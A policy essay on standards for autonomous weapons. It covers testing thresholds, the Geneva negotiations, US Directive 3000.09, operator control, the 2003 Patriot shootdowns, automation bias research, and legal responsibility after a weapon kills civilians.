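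Turkey was right that absolute predictability is unattainable. Part of the reason is the zero-failure rule, under which no finite number of trials without a failure brings the upper bound on the failure rate down to zero. But hardly anyone was asking for a guarantee. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan said explicitly that it was not seeking one and was open to a qualifier. It wanted to keep the concept of predictability because people have to predict a weapon's behaviour to anticipate its effects. Switzerland asked how a state could assess collateral damage, and so comply with the law, without being able to predict those effects.

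Turkey's suggested qualifiers also differ in strength. "Adequately" requires a weapon to be predictable enough for its use, while "to the extent feasible" requires only that its makers have done what they could. A munition could be as predictable as current engineering allows and still be too unpredictable to use near a town.

The United States preferred to delete the subparagraph, although it was willing to work on the concepts. Israel supported deletion, arguing that it was unclear what precise standards the terms set or how they related to IHL. Nottingham University also found "adequately reliable" unclear, but proposed definitions instead of deletion. It defined reliability as the probability that a weapon functions correctly, and predictability as the ability to anticipate its outputs and behaviour under foreseeable conditions of use.

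Testers can measure both reliability and predictability. A munition that fails in every snowstorm is unreliable in snow, but because those failures are predictable, a commander can avoid using it then. A munition that fails in 2 percent of missions for no apparent reason is more reliable overall, but nobody knows which missions to avoid. To test predictability, a team could record the range of failure rates it expects in each condition before the trials, then count how often the results fall outside that range.

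Negotiators could have kept the terms, adopted definitions like these, and let each state decide what "adequately" meant for each weapon. The final text contains neither requirement and gives engineers no measure of reliability to apply. Before the adoption, Turkey said it was joining consensus on the text "as a technical reference", according to the United Nations transcript.

### Should a standard set a number?

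No public standard appears to set a maximum rate at which an autonomous weapon may attack the wrong target. The Department of Defense advises testers to define "clear, measurable metrics" for each task and lets them set the figures. MIL-STD-882E gives example probability bands for hazards, with "improbable" meaning less than one in a million over an item's life, but does not apply these bands to software. Contracts may contain pass marks, but ministries seldom publish them.

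Amended Protocol II to the CCW, adopted in 1996, sets numerical limits on how many remotely delivered mines may remain dangerous. At most 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. To support the one-in-1,000 figure, a manufacturer would need to test 2,995 mines without a failure, which is feasible for a cheap, mass-produced device.

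The example shows that states can agree by consensus on an error rate for a weapon. A public limit gives suppliers a clear target and makes it harder for a ministry to lower the pass mark after a disappointing trial. It also lets critics say exactly what a government has abandoned if it backs away from a commitment. In 2008 the Pentagon announced that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded, but it dropped the deadline in 2017.

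Target recognition is harder to regulate with a universal numerical limit. A mine's failure to self-destruct is a similar fault in most places, but how often a system mistakes civilian vehicles for targets depends on the local vehicles, the weather and what the enemy is doing. A limit of one such mistake per 1,000 civilian vehicles would be far too lax for a busy road and perhaps needlessly strict for an empty desert. Suppliers could meet it by testing on vehicles that are easy to identify. Some commanders might also treat it as legal permission to attack one civilian vehicle in every thousand.

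These objections are strong against setting one number for all weapons and places, but weak against requiring each ministry to choose a number. An international standard could require each ministry to set, before testing, a maximum rate of wrong attacks for every operating envelope. It could also prescribe the confidence level, the definition of a failure, the mix of traffic and how to count similar trials. Ministries might still choose different limits, but one that chose 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent would know that it needed ten times as many trials.

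Some ministries would find that they could not afford enough testing to show that a munition met the limit they wanted. They could narrow the munition's task, add an independent safeguard or keep a person in charge of each attack. If they accepted a weaker claim instead, the official who signed the approval would at least have the weaker figure in writing.

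## Authorising and operating the system

Even after good test results and a favourable legal review, senior officials must approve a weapon before it enters service. Commanders and crews must then keep within the conditions of that approval. The best-known public rules on both are in US Directive 3000.09.

### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) bans no type of weapon, but it requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons in addition to the ordinary procurement process. According to Lawfare, many people, even inside the department, believe that it bans certain weapons. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for counter-drone weapons, said that policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. He was "simply wrong", according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous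 Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The confusion has persisted since the 2023 revision. A statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites the directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive requires only "appropriate" human judgement, which a commander might exercise before launch, and does not require an operator in the loop.

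An official first has to classify a new weapon. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the Geneva one and includes weapons that an operator can override. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The hypothetical munition searches for three models of tank, which do not count as a specific group, so it is autonomous. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unguided munitions.

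The official then checks four exemptions from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

In the second and third cases, the weapon may select only equipment as a target, not people. A Phalanx gun defending a crewed ship is exempt. A Patriot in auto-fire mode is also exempt in its usual role. The munition needs the review because it searches for tanks and doesn't defend anything. Exempt weapons still need realistic tests, a legal review and trained crews.

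A weapon that isn't exempt needs approval twice, from three officials each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; the Vice Chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have confirmed that the controls, tactics and training allow it |
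| Operation | The system stays within the intended time and area, or stops or asks the operator; its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Crews understand its limits, can see its status and can switch functions on and off |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
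| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | The tests have assessed performance, and engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

At both points the officials also check that any AI is consistent with the department's ethical principles. A working group of lawyers, testers and military staff supports them and can advise a programme on whether it needs the review.

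Formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, so a laboratory can build and fly an early version of the munition without the three officials' approval. "Fielding" covers any operational use, including that of prototypes, so an army that wants to send its first 500 munitions to the front must pass the second review even if it calls them experimental.

Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The directive makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. If the department has set such thresholds, it has not published them.

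Approval covers a particular version and use. A new version needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved. That wording leaves room for the same dispute as "substantial" did in Geneva.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The waiver doesn't cover the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. However, it has no expiry date and no rule on what counts as urgent.

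It is unclear how often anyone uses these procedures. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. This was seven years after the first version of the directive, so either no programme had met the conditions for review or the department had waived it for those that did. A law of December 2024 requires the department to report to Congress each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, which should let legislators see whether any now go through the review.

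### The overdue update and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The January 2023 version is still the latest public one. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department on 5 June to issue an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review the directive every year after that. The department had not published an update by early December. It may have issued one without publishing it, since it has to notify only the congressional defence committees of changes, within 30 days.

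The memorandum could lead to a stricter directive or a looser one. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for systems whose users can monitor them and take corrective action. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, worried about a rushed rewrite. Besides the danger to civilians, Gallego (2026) warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking allied troops or local civilians so that the host country would close its bases to American forces.

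Others want the directive to cover more. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still apply it mainly to drones and munitions, although software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to many drones could soon select and engage targets by itself. Extending the definition to that software, as CSIS proposes, would close a gap, because a senior review of each drone might never examine the program that commands them all. But CSIS would include any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could cover a program that only routes fuel trucks. Human Rights Watch (2023) made a more basic complaint, calling the current version of the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns.

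Congress may settle some of this by statute. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write the review process into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would also define "appropriate levels of human judgment" by requiring supervision, a means of stopping the weapon, fail-safes for manual control and records of how the system selects targets. The House committee's version would give the Pentagon more freedom. Liang considered the Senate text's final passage uncertain.

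The Pentagon is creating an organisation that would need approval under the directive more often than any other. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to address a procurement system that can't keep up with technology, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. Under a memo of 30 November, the command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed systems, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

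The directive applies to every part of the department, so the new command won't be exempt. The directive assigns different duties to developers and users. The military services and Special Operations Command develop weapons, arrange legal reviews, certify crews and apply for approval, while combatant commanders use weapons within the limits of that approval. The planners want "service-like" authorities for the new command, which would give it the duties of both developer and user. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't legislate, the defence secretary can delegate available powers.

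If the two roles were combined, a commander who hears that munitions are attacking harvesters could get the software fixed without going through another organisation. But the people who judge whether the munition is ready would answer to the officer who wants to use it. The update should therefore state which duties the command takes on and keep the two approvals outside the command. The department also needs staff for this work. Its office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

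### What commanders and crews must do

Under the directive, combatant commanders must use a weapon in line with its design, testing, certification, crew training and approval. The approved operating envelope is a maximum, and the commander must narrow it for each mission. Suppose the army has approved the munition for any 5 km square of open country without harvesters, and a reconnaissance drone detects refugees on a road through the southern half. The commander should limit the search area to the northern half and perhaps shorten the search, since the road may be full of people again within minutes.

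Rules of engagement are orders from a government or commander on when the military may use force, and they can be stricter than the law. Many rules, such as one to fire only on people who show hostile intent, depend on human perception. The munition cannot apply such a rule, so staff have to either convert it into criteria the software can follow, such as a list of tanks and an area that only the enemy occupies, or keep the decision with an operator. If neither is possible, the rules of engagement exclude the munition from that mission.

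The services must certify that operators have trained in the system's capabilities and tactics, and must periodically check that crews understand its limits under realistic conditions, including enemy deception. Crews learn little about those limits if they practise only successful attacks, so instructors should show them jammed links, decoys and objects that the system misidentifies with high confidence, and should fail trainees who approve every target.

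The interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. It must also show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A button marked "ready" would fail this standard if it allowed the munition to fire but some operators took the label to mean that the munition was waiting for permission.

The time an operator has to intervene can be calculated, but it is harder to guarantee. Suppose the munition flies at 40 metres per second, recognises a vehicle from 1,150 metres on a clear day and releases its warhead almost overhead. The operator has about 29 seconds. If checking the camera and pressing stop takes 10 seconds for each munition, and disarming takes another two, the operator can stop one munition after 12 seconds and a second after 22, but a third only after 32, which is too late. In rain the munition recognises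 vehicles from only 600 metres, so the operator has 15 seconds, enough to stop only one. The number of munitions per operator should therefore change with the weather.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a "temporal minimum" that would make semi-autonomous operation the default and full autonomy an exception for particular missions. A fixed minimum would suit the munition but not a ship's air defence, which would always need the exception. It also would not ensure that operators pay attention during that time, as a tired operator could be looking at another screen.

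Crews and commanders also need to know when to stop using a weapon altogether. The directive requires monitoring for changes that could cause failures, but doesn't name any event that automatically suspends a system. A ministry could add such events, which for the munition might include any attack on a protected vehicle, any flight outside the boundary, a new enemy decoy that fools it, or a software version that differs from the approved one. Any operator should be able to suspend the munition locally, but lifting the suspension should require someone outside the unit, because the unit may be desperate to have it back.

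The supplier may learn of a fault first, for example from another customer. Under NSPM-11, contracts or other means must ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents a commercial dispute from leaving soldiers without a weapon during a battle. It also means that a supplier can't remotely disable a dangerous version without that approval, so the contract should require the supplier to warn a named official within hours.

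### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

The British board of inquiry into the first shooting, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's criteria for that class covered missiles from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification query and received no reply, most likely because a power fault had disabled the Tornado's transponder. The battery also lacked the codes for a second,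 unencrypted identification mode. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

The crew knew little about the aircraft around them. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio link through another battery. They had completed their training, but it focused on generic threats and didn't prepare them to spot false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The person in charge of this attack had a minute to think but still misidentified the aircraft, as the system had.

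US Central Command's inquiry found that the second Patriot unit had mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi ballistic missile. Paul Scharre describes the events in more detail in *Army of None* (2018). A false missile track appeared on the Patriot's screens, probably because of interference between radars. A commander told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready" but did not order it to fire. The system was in auto-fire mode, so it fired missiles once the launchers were ready.

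In 2005 the Defense Science Board reported on the Patriot's performance. The system had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, eight of them with confirmed success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, roughly 4,500 for each missile engaged. With some 60 Patriot units watching, the system had millions of opportunities to make an error involving friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone. The board criticised the identification equipment, the poor sharing of information and the system's largely automatic operation. It wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support them.

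| Fault | Standard that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|
| Overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Validation against the threats and friendly aircraft in that theatre |
| Transponder failure and missing codes | Checks before each mission, and a ban on treating silence alone as proof of an enemy |
| No view of the wider airspace | A condition that a battery without its data links may fire only under tighter rules |
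| Training in generic threats | Certification on local threats and false alarms |
| A false track from nearby radars | Tests with several batteries working close together |
| "Ready" leading directly to a launch | An interface that shows what the system will do next |
| A second shooting ten days after the first | Suspension of automatic fire until investigators understand the first case |

Iraq was firing ballistic missiles, and under the suspension in the last row, a Patriot waiting for an operator might have missed one. A sensible suspension would have allowed automatic fire only against missiles that a second sensor had confirmed, and only from batteries with working links.

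The senior review in Directive 3000.09 would probably not have helped in 2003. The directive dates from 2012, and even now a supervised Patriot defending troops against missiles would be exempt from the review. The exemption makes sense because such systems have been in use for decades and need to react fast. But it leaves safety dependent on the ordinary tests, checks and training, most of which had gaps in 2003.

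### Automation bias

Automation bias can make people miss a problem because the machine gives no alert, or act on an alert that other evidence contradicts. Linda Skitka and colleagues measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had reliable instruments, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid missed about 41 percent of such events, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Most students with the aid also followed it when it wrongly prompted them to act, even though their instruments showed that it was wrong.

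In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. The participants were from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. After giving a first answer, some received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, and the researchers varied how capable they said the analyst or system was. All participants could then change their answers, and the researchers examined who did.

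People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew the most. If the same applies to crews, a short introductory course could make them worse at catching errors than no course. The study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so it can't establish that more training would fix the problem. Its participants were also civilians answering a survey, with no lives at stake.

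Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested decisions with higher apparent stakes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to classify one of them from memory and decide whether to launch a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with each choice at random, and participants reversed their decisions in most cases where it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent before the advice to about 50 percent after it, no better than chance. The task was deliberately hard, and participants had little to go on besides a fading memory, as do some crews working at night with a poor camera.

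When operators see an AI system's advice may matter as much as their training. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants in fictional criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Incorrect advice impaired participants' judgements more when they saw it before making their own. A decision-support system could therefore show an officer the image first, record the officer's answer and only then reveal its own classification. This takes longer, and an officer under pressure will be tempted to enter any answer just to see the system's.

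Commanders can look for automation bias during operations by counting how often operators reject a program's alerts. On a road where two-thirds of the alerts are false, an operator who has accepted 200 in a row is almost certainly not checking them. Supervisors could also insert false alerts to test operators, as airport security managers insert images of weapons into baggage scans. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 doesn't discuss trust between machines and their operators, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*.

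### Fielding weapons in wartime

Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS. If each type changed once a month and every change needed a senior review, three officials would have to decide 4,800 cases a year, or about 19 every working day. Most of these drones still have pilots and would be exempt from the American review, but that is changing because jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone.

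Autonomy helps most in the final approach, when jamming is often worst. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that software guidance in this phase could raise a drone's success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Soldiers under attack will not want to wait months for this improvement. People also die because of delay, including civilians whom a working drone might have protected.

Both sides in Ukraine build their software largely from the bottom up. Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and grew as units asked for new functions. This gives developers quick and honest feedback on what works. It reveals less about harm to civilians, because the soldiers who report faults seldom see it.

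Field modification can also change a weapon's legal and technical category without anyone noticing. If a pilot selects a truck and software guides the drone through the last 500 metres, the drone is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. A technician might then change a setting so that the drone looks for the nearest similar truck if it loses the first one. The drone would now select its own target, and an American unit would need both senior approvals or a waiver before using it. The directive forbids commanders to modify exempt weapons in this way without approval, but a unit won't seek approval if it regards the change as a minor repair.

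CSIS argues that indefinite caution carries its own risks, because Russia is learning from using autonomous systems in combat. The same paper finds that no one has yet fielded a fully autonomous drone, though Russia's V2U has come closest. The gap with Russia may therefore be smaller than the argument suggests. CSIS wants the United States to gain experience through training and exercises, which would expose many faults without putting civilians at risk.

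American officials are shortening procedures for defensive weapons too. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). A later memo is meant to reform the approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons could qualify for the same exemption as the Patriot, which makes the ordinary approvals more important. Near an airport, for example, friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy drones, and a counter-drone gun could mistake one for a target.

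Armies can prepare for urgent changes before a war. They could approve a family of munitions in advance and list what a unit may alter on its own, such as radio frequencies, batteries and map displays. Changes to the target list, the recognition software, the score at which the munition attacks or the stop function would go to a small team near the front, with a lawyer and a tester who could run a fixed set of tests overnight. Armies could design the munition to arm only if its software had that team's digital signature. If a commander can't wait overnight, a waiver could allow the change for 30 days in one area. The munition would then lock unless someone had tested the change and signed for it.

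## Investigating failures and assigning responsibility

After a weapon kills the wrong people, investigators must find out what it did and what everyone responsible for it knew at the time. They can do this only if somebody arranged beforehand to keep the evidence. On 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Nine months later, the public still does not know how much AI software influenced the choice of target.

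### What to record

Suppose the hypothetical tank-hunting munition destroys a harvester and kills the driver. The software may have misidentified the harvester, or the unit may have loaded the wrong version. The operator may not have been watching, or the commander may have ignored the ban on use over farmland at harvest time. Investigators need several kinds of record to tell these causes apart.

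| Record | Contents | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | The recognition program, the boundary monitor and settings such as the score needed to attack | Whether the unit flew the version that reviewers approved |
| Sensor data | Images, position and radio signals before each attack | Whether a careful person could have recognised the harvester |
| System outputs | Classifications, scores and warnings | Whether the software made the error |
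| Operator actions | What the screen displayed, and each command with its time | Whether the operator had a real chance to stop the attack |
| Orders and limits | The square, deadline, target list, conditions of the legal review and names of those who approved them | Whether the commander sent the munition somewhere it should not have gone |

Incomplete records can lead investigators to blame the wrong person. For example, if the army logs only the operator's commands, investigators will see that the operator failed to press stop, but not that the screen had labelled a harvester as a tank.

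Good records can also show that a machine worked correctly. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's data tapes showed that it had been climbing. Navy investigators could therefore tell that the radar had measured correctly and that people had misread or misreported the result.

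A small drone has less room for such records. At ten images a second, a 30-minute search produces 18,000 images, or about 3.6 gigabytes if each takes up 200 kilobytes. The drone may not return, so before each attack it should transmit at least one image, its position, the classification and the score. The clocks on the drone and the operator's console must also agree. If the console's clock is three seconds behind the drone's, a stop command sent just after the warhead's release will appear to have been sent before it, and investigators may conclude that the drone ignored an order.

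The unit that made the attack should not hold the only copy of the attack records. An office outside the unit could keep another copy for years, because news of civilian deaths can take months to reach an army. That copy could have a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes. The supplier also needs to keep old software versions and their training data so that investigators can run the recorded images through the same version again.

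### The Geneva dispute over "traceable"

The September 2026 draft in Geneva would have called for autonomous weapons to be traceable, but the United Kingdom objected to the word. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that traceability generally means being able to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs, rather than tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. The United Kingdom considered this so close to explainability that it suggested using only "explainability", though it did not object to keeping traceability if the text tied it to explainability.

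Mexico welcomed the term as part of the basis for human control and accountability. Peru also wanted it, and Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability cornerstones of compliance with the law.

The British definition fairly describes how engineers use the word, but a system can have one of the two properties without the other. A complete log might prove that an approved version of the software gave the harvester a score of 88, while nobody can explain why. A supplier might explain well how its program usually recognises tanks but have no record of which version flew that day. To assign responsibility, an investigator often needs the log more than the explanation.

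To resolve the dispute, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed dropping the label "traceable" and adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations. It said that states should retain records, such as operational logs, sufficient to review how a weapon functioned. This would have given armies something specific to do. The final text does not include the word "traceable".

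The paragraph on investigations in the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS had weaknesses. It called for "internal" mechanisms to investigate possible violations of IHL. Peru was willing to delete the word "internal", and Ukraine said that the duty to investigate does not fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. Mozambique wanted each state to decide how to carry out the duty. Because the duty covers only possible violations of IHL, it also leaves out near misses, such as a munition that crosses its boundary and hits nothing. Aviation investigators study near misses to find faults before anyone dies, and armies could do the same.

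The draft says that states, parties to a conflict and individuals all remain responsible, but it doesn't identify who should answer for the harvester driver's death. The law requires different proof for each of the four main candidates.

### The state

A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is fairly easy, because Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do. If a soldier launches a munition, a victim's family doesn't have to identify which officer or programmer made the mistake.

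Proving a breach is harder. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the rule of distinction is objective, so the target must actually be a military objective, but the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that it is one. A failure to take all feasible precautions is a separate violation. With an autonomous weapon, nobody formed a belief about this particular harvester. The dispute is therefore about whether the army could reasonably expect the munition to spare harvesters, and most of the evidence is in test reports the army controls.

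In *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, Akshaya Kumar of Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that a government responsible for an unlawful attack owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. She contrasts this with the "ex gratia" payments the United States has made after some strikes, which admit no wrongdoing. Victims can seldom compel reparation, since the International Court of Justice hears only cases between states, and only with their consent. Iran sued the United States there over the 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655. In 1996 the United States settled, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

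### The commander

Commanders answer for attacks they order, under the same tests of intent as anyone else. They can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor has to prove that forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime because the commander failed to control them properly. The prosecutor must also prove that the commander knew about the crime, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. The Statute applies a stricter test to civilian superiors, who must have known or consciously disregarded clear information, though Just Security describes conscious disregard as the test for commanders.

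The rule requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which is a problem with autonomous weapons because a machine cannot commit one. If the munition attacked the harvester and no soldier meant it to, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented.

Prosecutors would then have to focus on the commander's own decisions. A single wrong attack may surprise the commander, but if the unit has reported five attacks on harvesters and the commander launches again over the same farmland, prosecutors can much more easily prove that the commander knew the risk. The incident reports, and proof that the commander received them, may be more important evidence than anything recorded on the drone.

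### The operator

Under the Rome Statute, intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects is a war crime. Just Security concludes that even gross negligence does not satisfy the intent requirement. An operator who launched the munition against tanks and never saw the harvester would almost certainly lack the required intent.

Lawyers disagree about whether someone who attacks civilians recklessly, meaning that they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk, acts wilfully. Kumar cites the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held in 2003 that they do. The US military generally interprets "willfully" as requiring a deliberate act. After American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, US military investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military still concluded that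 there had been no war crime, because nobody had targeted the hospital intentionally.

Military discipline has a lower threshold. Under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, a court-martial can convict a service member of dereliction if they had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. Prosecutors need not prove intent to hit a civilian object. An article in Just Security calls this the more realistic charge for a targeting error, although the charge does not cover civilian contractors.

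Decision-support software makes an operator's state of mind harder to prove. An officer who trusts a recommendation displayed with high confidence because of automation bias may never have recognised the risk, which suggests negligence rather than recklessness. Investigators may also blame the operator too readily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a system they hardly controlled. If an operator failed to notice a harvester while watching 20 munitions, investigators should ask who decided that one person could watch that many.

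### The developer and the manufacturer

A programmer can be criminally responsible for helping someone commit a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the help must be for the purpose of facilitating the crime, while some other tribunals have required only knowledge. An honest mistake in the training data, which the programmer may have made years before the war, meets neither test. A manager who knows that a munition attacks ambulances and hides the test results faces greater legal risk, though fraud would probably be easier to prove than a war crime. At the Geneva talks, a lawyer for an observer group wanted states to remember that people in private companies design, program and test these weapons, and that their conduct may also meet the standards for individual responsibility.

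A civil claim against the company usually requires proof that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If the contract allowed the munition to mistake one harvester in 200 for a tank, the company will say that it delivered what the army ordered. It may also blame the army's settings or the enemy's decoys. It can be hard to show which training images caused the software's error, or whether better ones would have prevented it.

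American law gives military suppliers further protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the government and the makers of the Vincennes' air-defence system. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992 because US law excludes claims arising from combat.

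The army can still use the contract to withhold payment, demand repairs or ban a supplier from future work. These penalties may improve the next munition, but they don't compensate the driver's family.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it is unethical to use autonomous weapons if nobody can fairly answer for the deaths they cause, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each killing.

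Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned buyers that the machine would sometimes choose the wrong target, and a machine that learns can act in ways they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander gives the order, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander doesn't control which people it kills. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their officers to control fully but not independent enough to bear full responsibility.

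One reply to Sparrow is that existing weapons lack the kind of autonomy he had in mind. The munition looks for three models of tank because people programmed it to, and it can't choose a different goal. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility should be shared among the people who set the conditions in which a machine acts, much as armies already share it along the chain of command. This works well when each person made an identifiable mistake, but less well when 30 people each made a reasonable decision and the weapon still killed a farmer.

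Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) ask whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and deny that responsibility is the crucial issue. They conclude that some weapons could meet this test, provided the public regulates their design. On this view, a commander who uses a well-tested munition within its limits may be blameless even if it kills a civilian, as is sometimes true of artillery. But this approach puts a heavy burden on whoever decides how much risk civilians should bear.

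The lawyer Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would pay for serious harm from its autonomous weapons without victims having to prove that an individual committed a crime. This would close the gap in compensation, but it would not satisfy Sparrow, because paying a family is different from holding someone responsible for the killing.

Sparrow's conclusion that nobody can justly be held responsible for deaths caused by autonomous weapons is too broad for present weapons, since people choose the targets, limits and acceptable error rates and can answer for those choices. There is still a narrower legal gap, because a death may result from several careless decisions, none deliberate enough for a war-crimes conviction, while the only party with a clear duty to pay is a state that nobody can take to court.

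### What a standard changes

A standard can help prove that somebody had a duty. If a binding military order requires a target file to have images less than 90 days old, an officer who skips the check may be guilty of dereliction even if the attack harms nobody. A voluntary technical standard does not create that duty by itself, but a court can use it as evidence of what careful people in the field do.

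Breaching a standard is weaker evidence of recklessness than of negligence, because recklessness depends on what the person knew. An officer who never heard of the 90-day rule may be negligent. The evidence of recklessness is much stronger if the officer read a warning that the images were ten years old and dismissed it. The prosecution must still show that the breach caused the harm. If the signed version would have attacked the same harvester, the missing signature did not cause the driver's death.

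Compliance with a standard is useful evidence for the defence, but should not be enough by itself. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, although most of the industry did not provide them either. Similarly, a commander who can see harvesters in the square can't defend launching the munition on the grounds that it passed every test. The law requires feasible precautions in the actual circumstances, which may differ from those anticipated when the standard was written.

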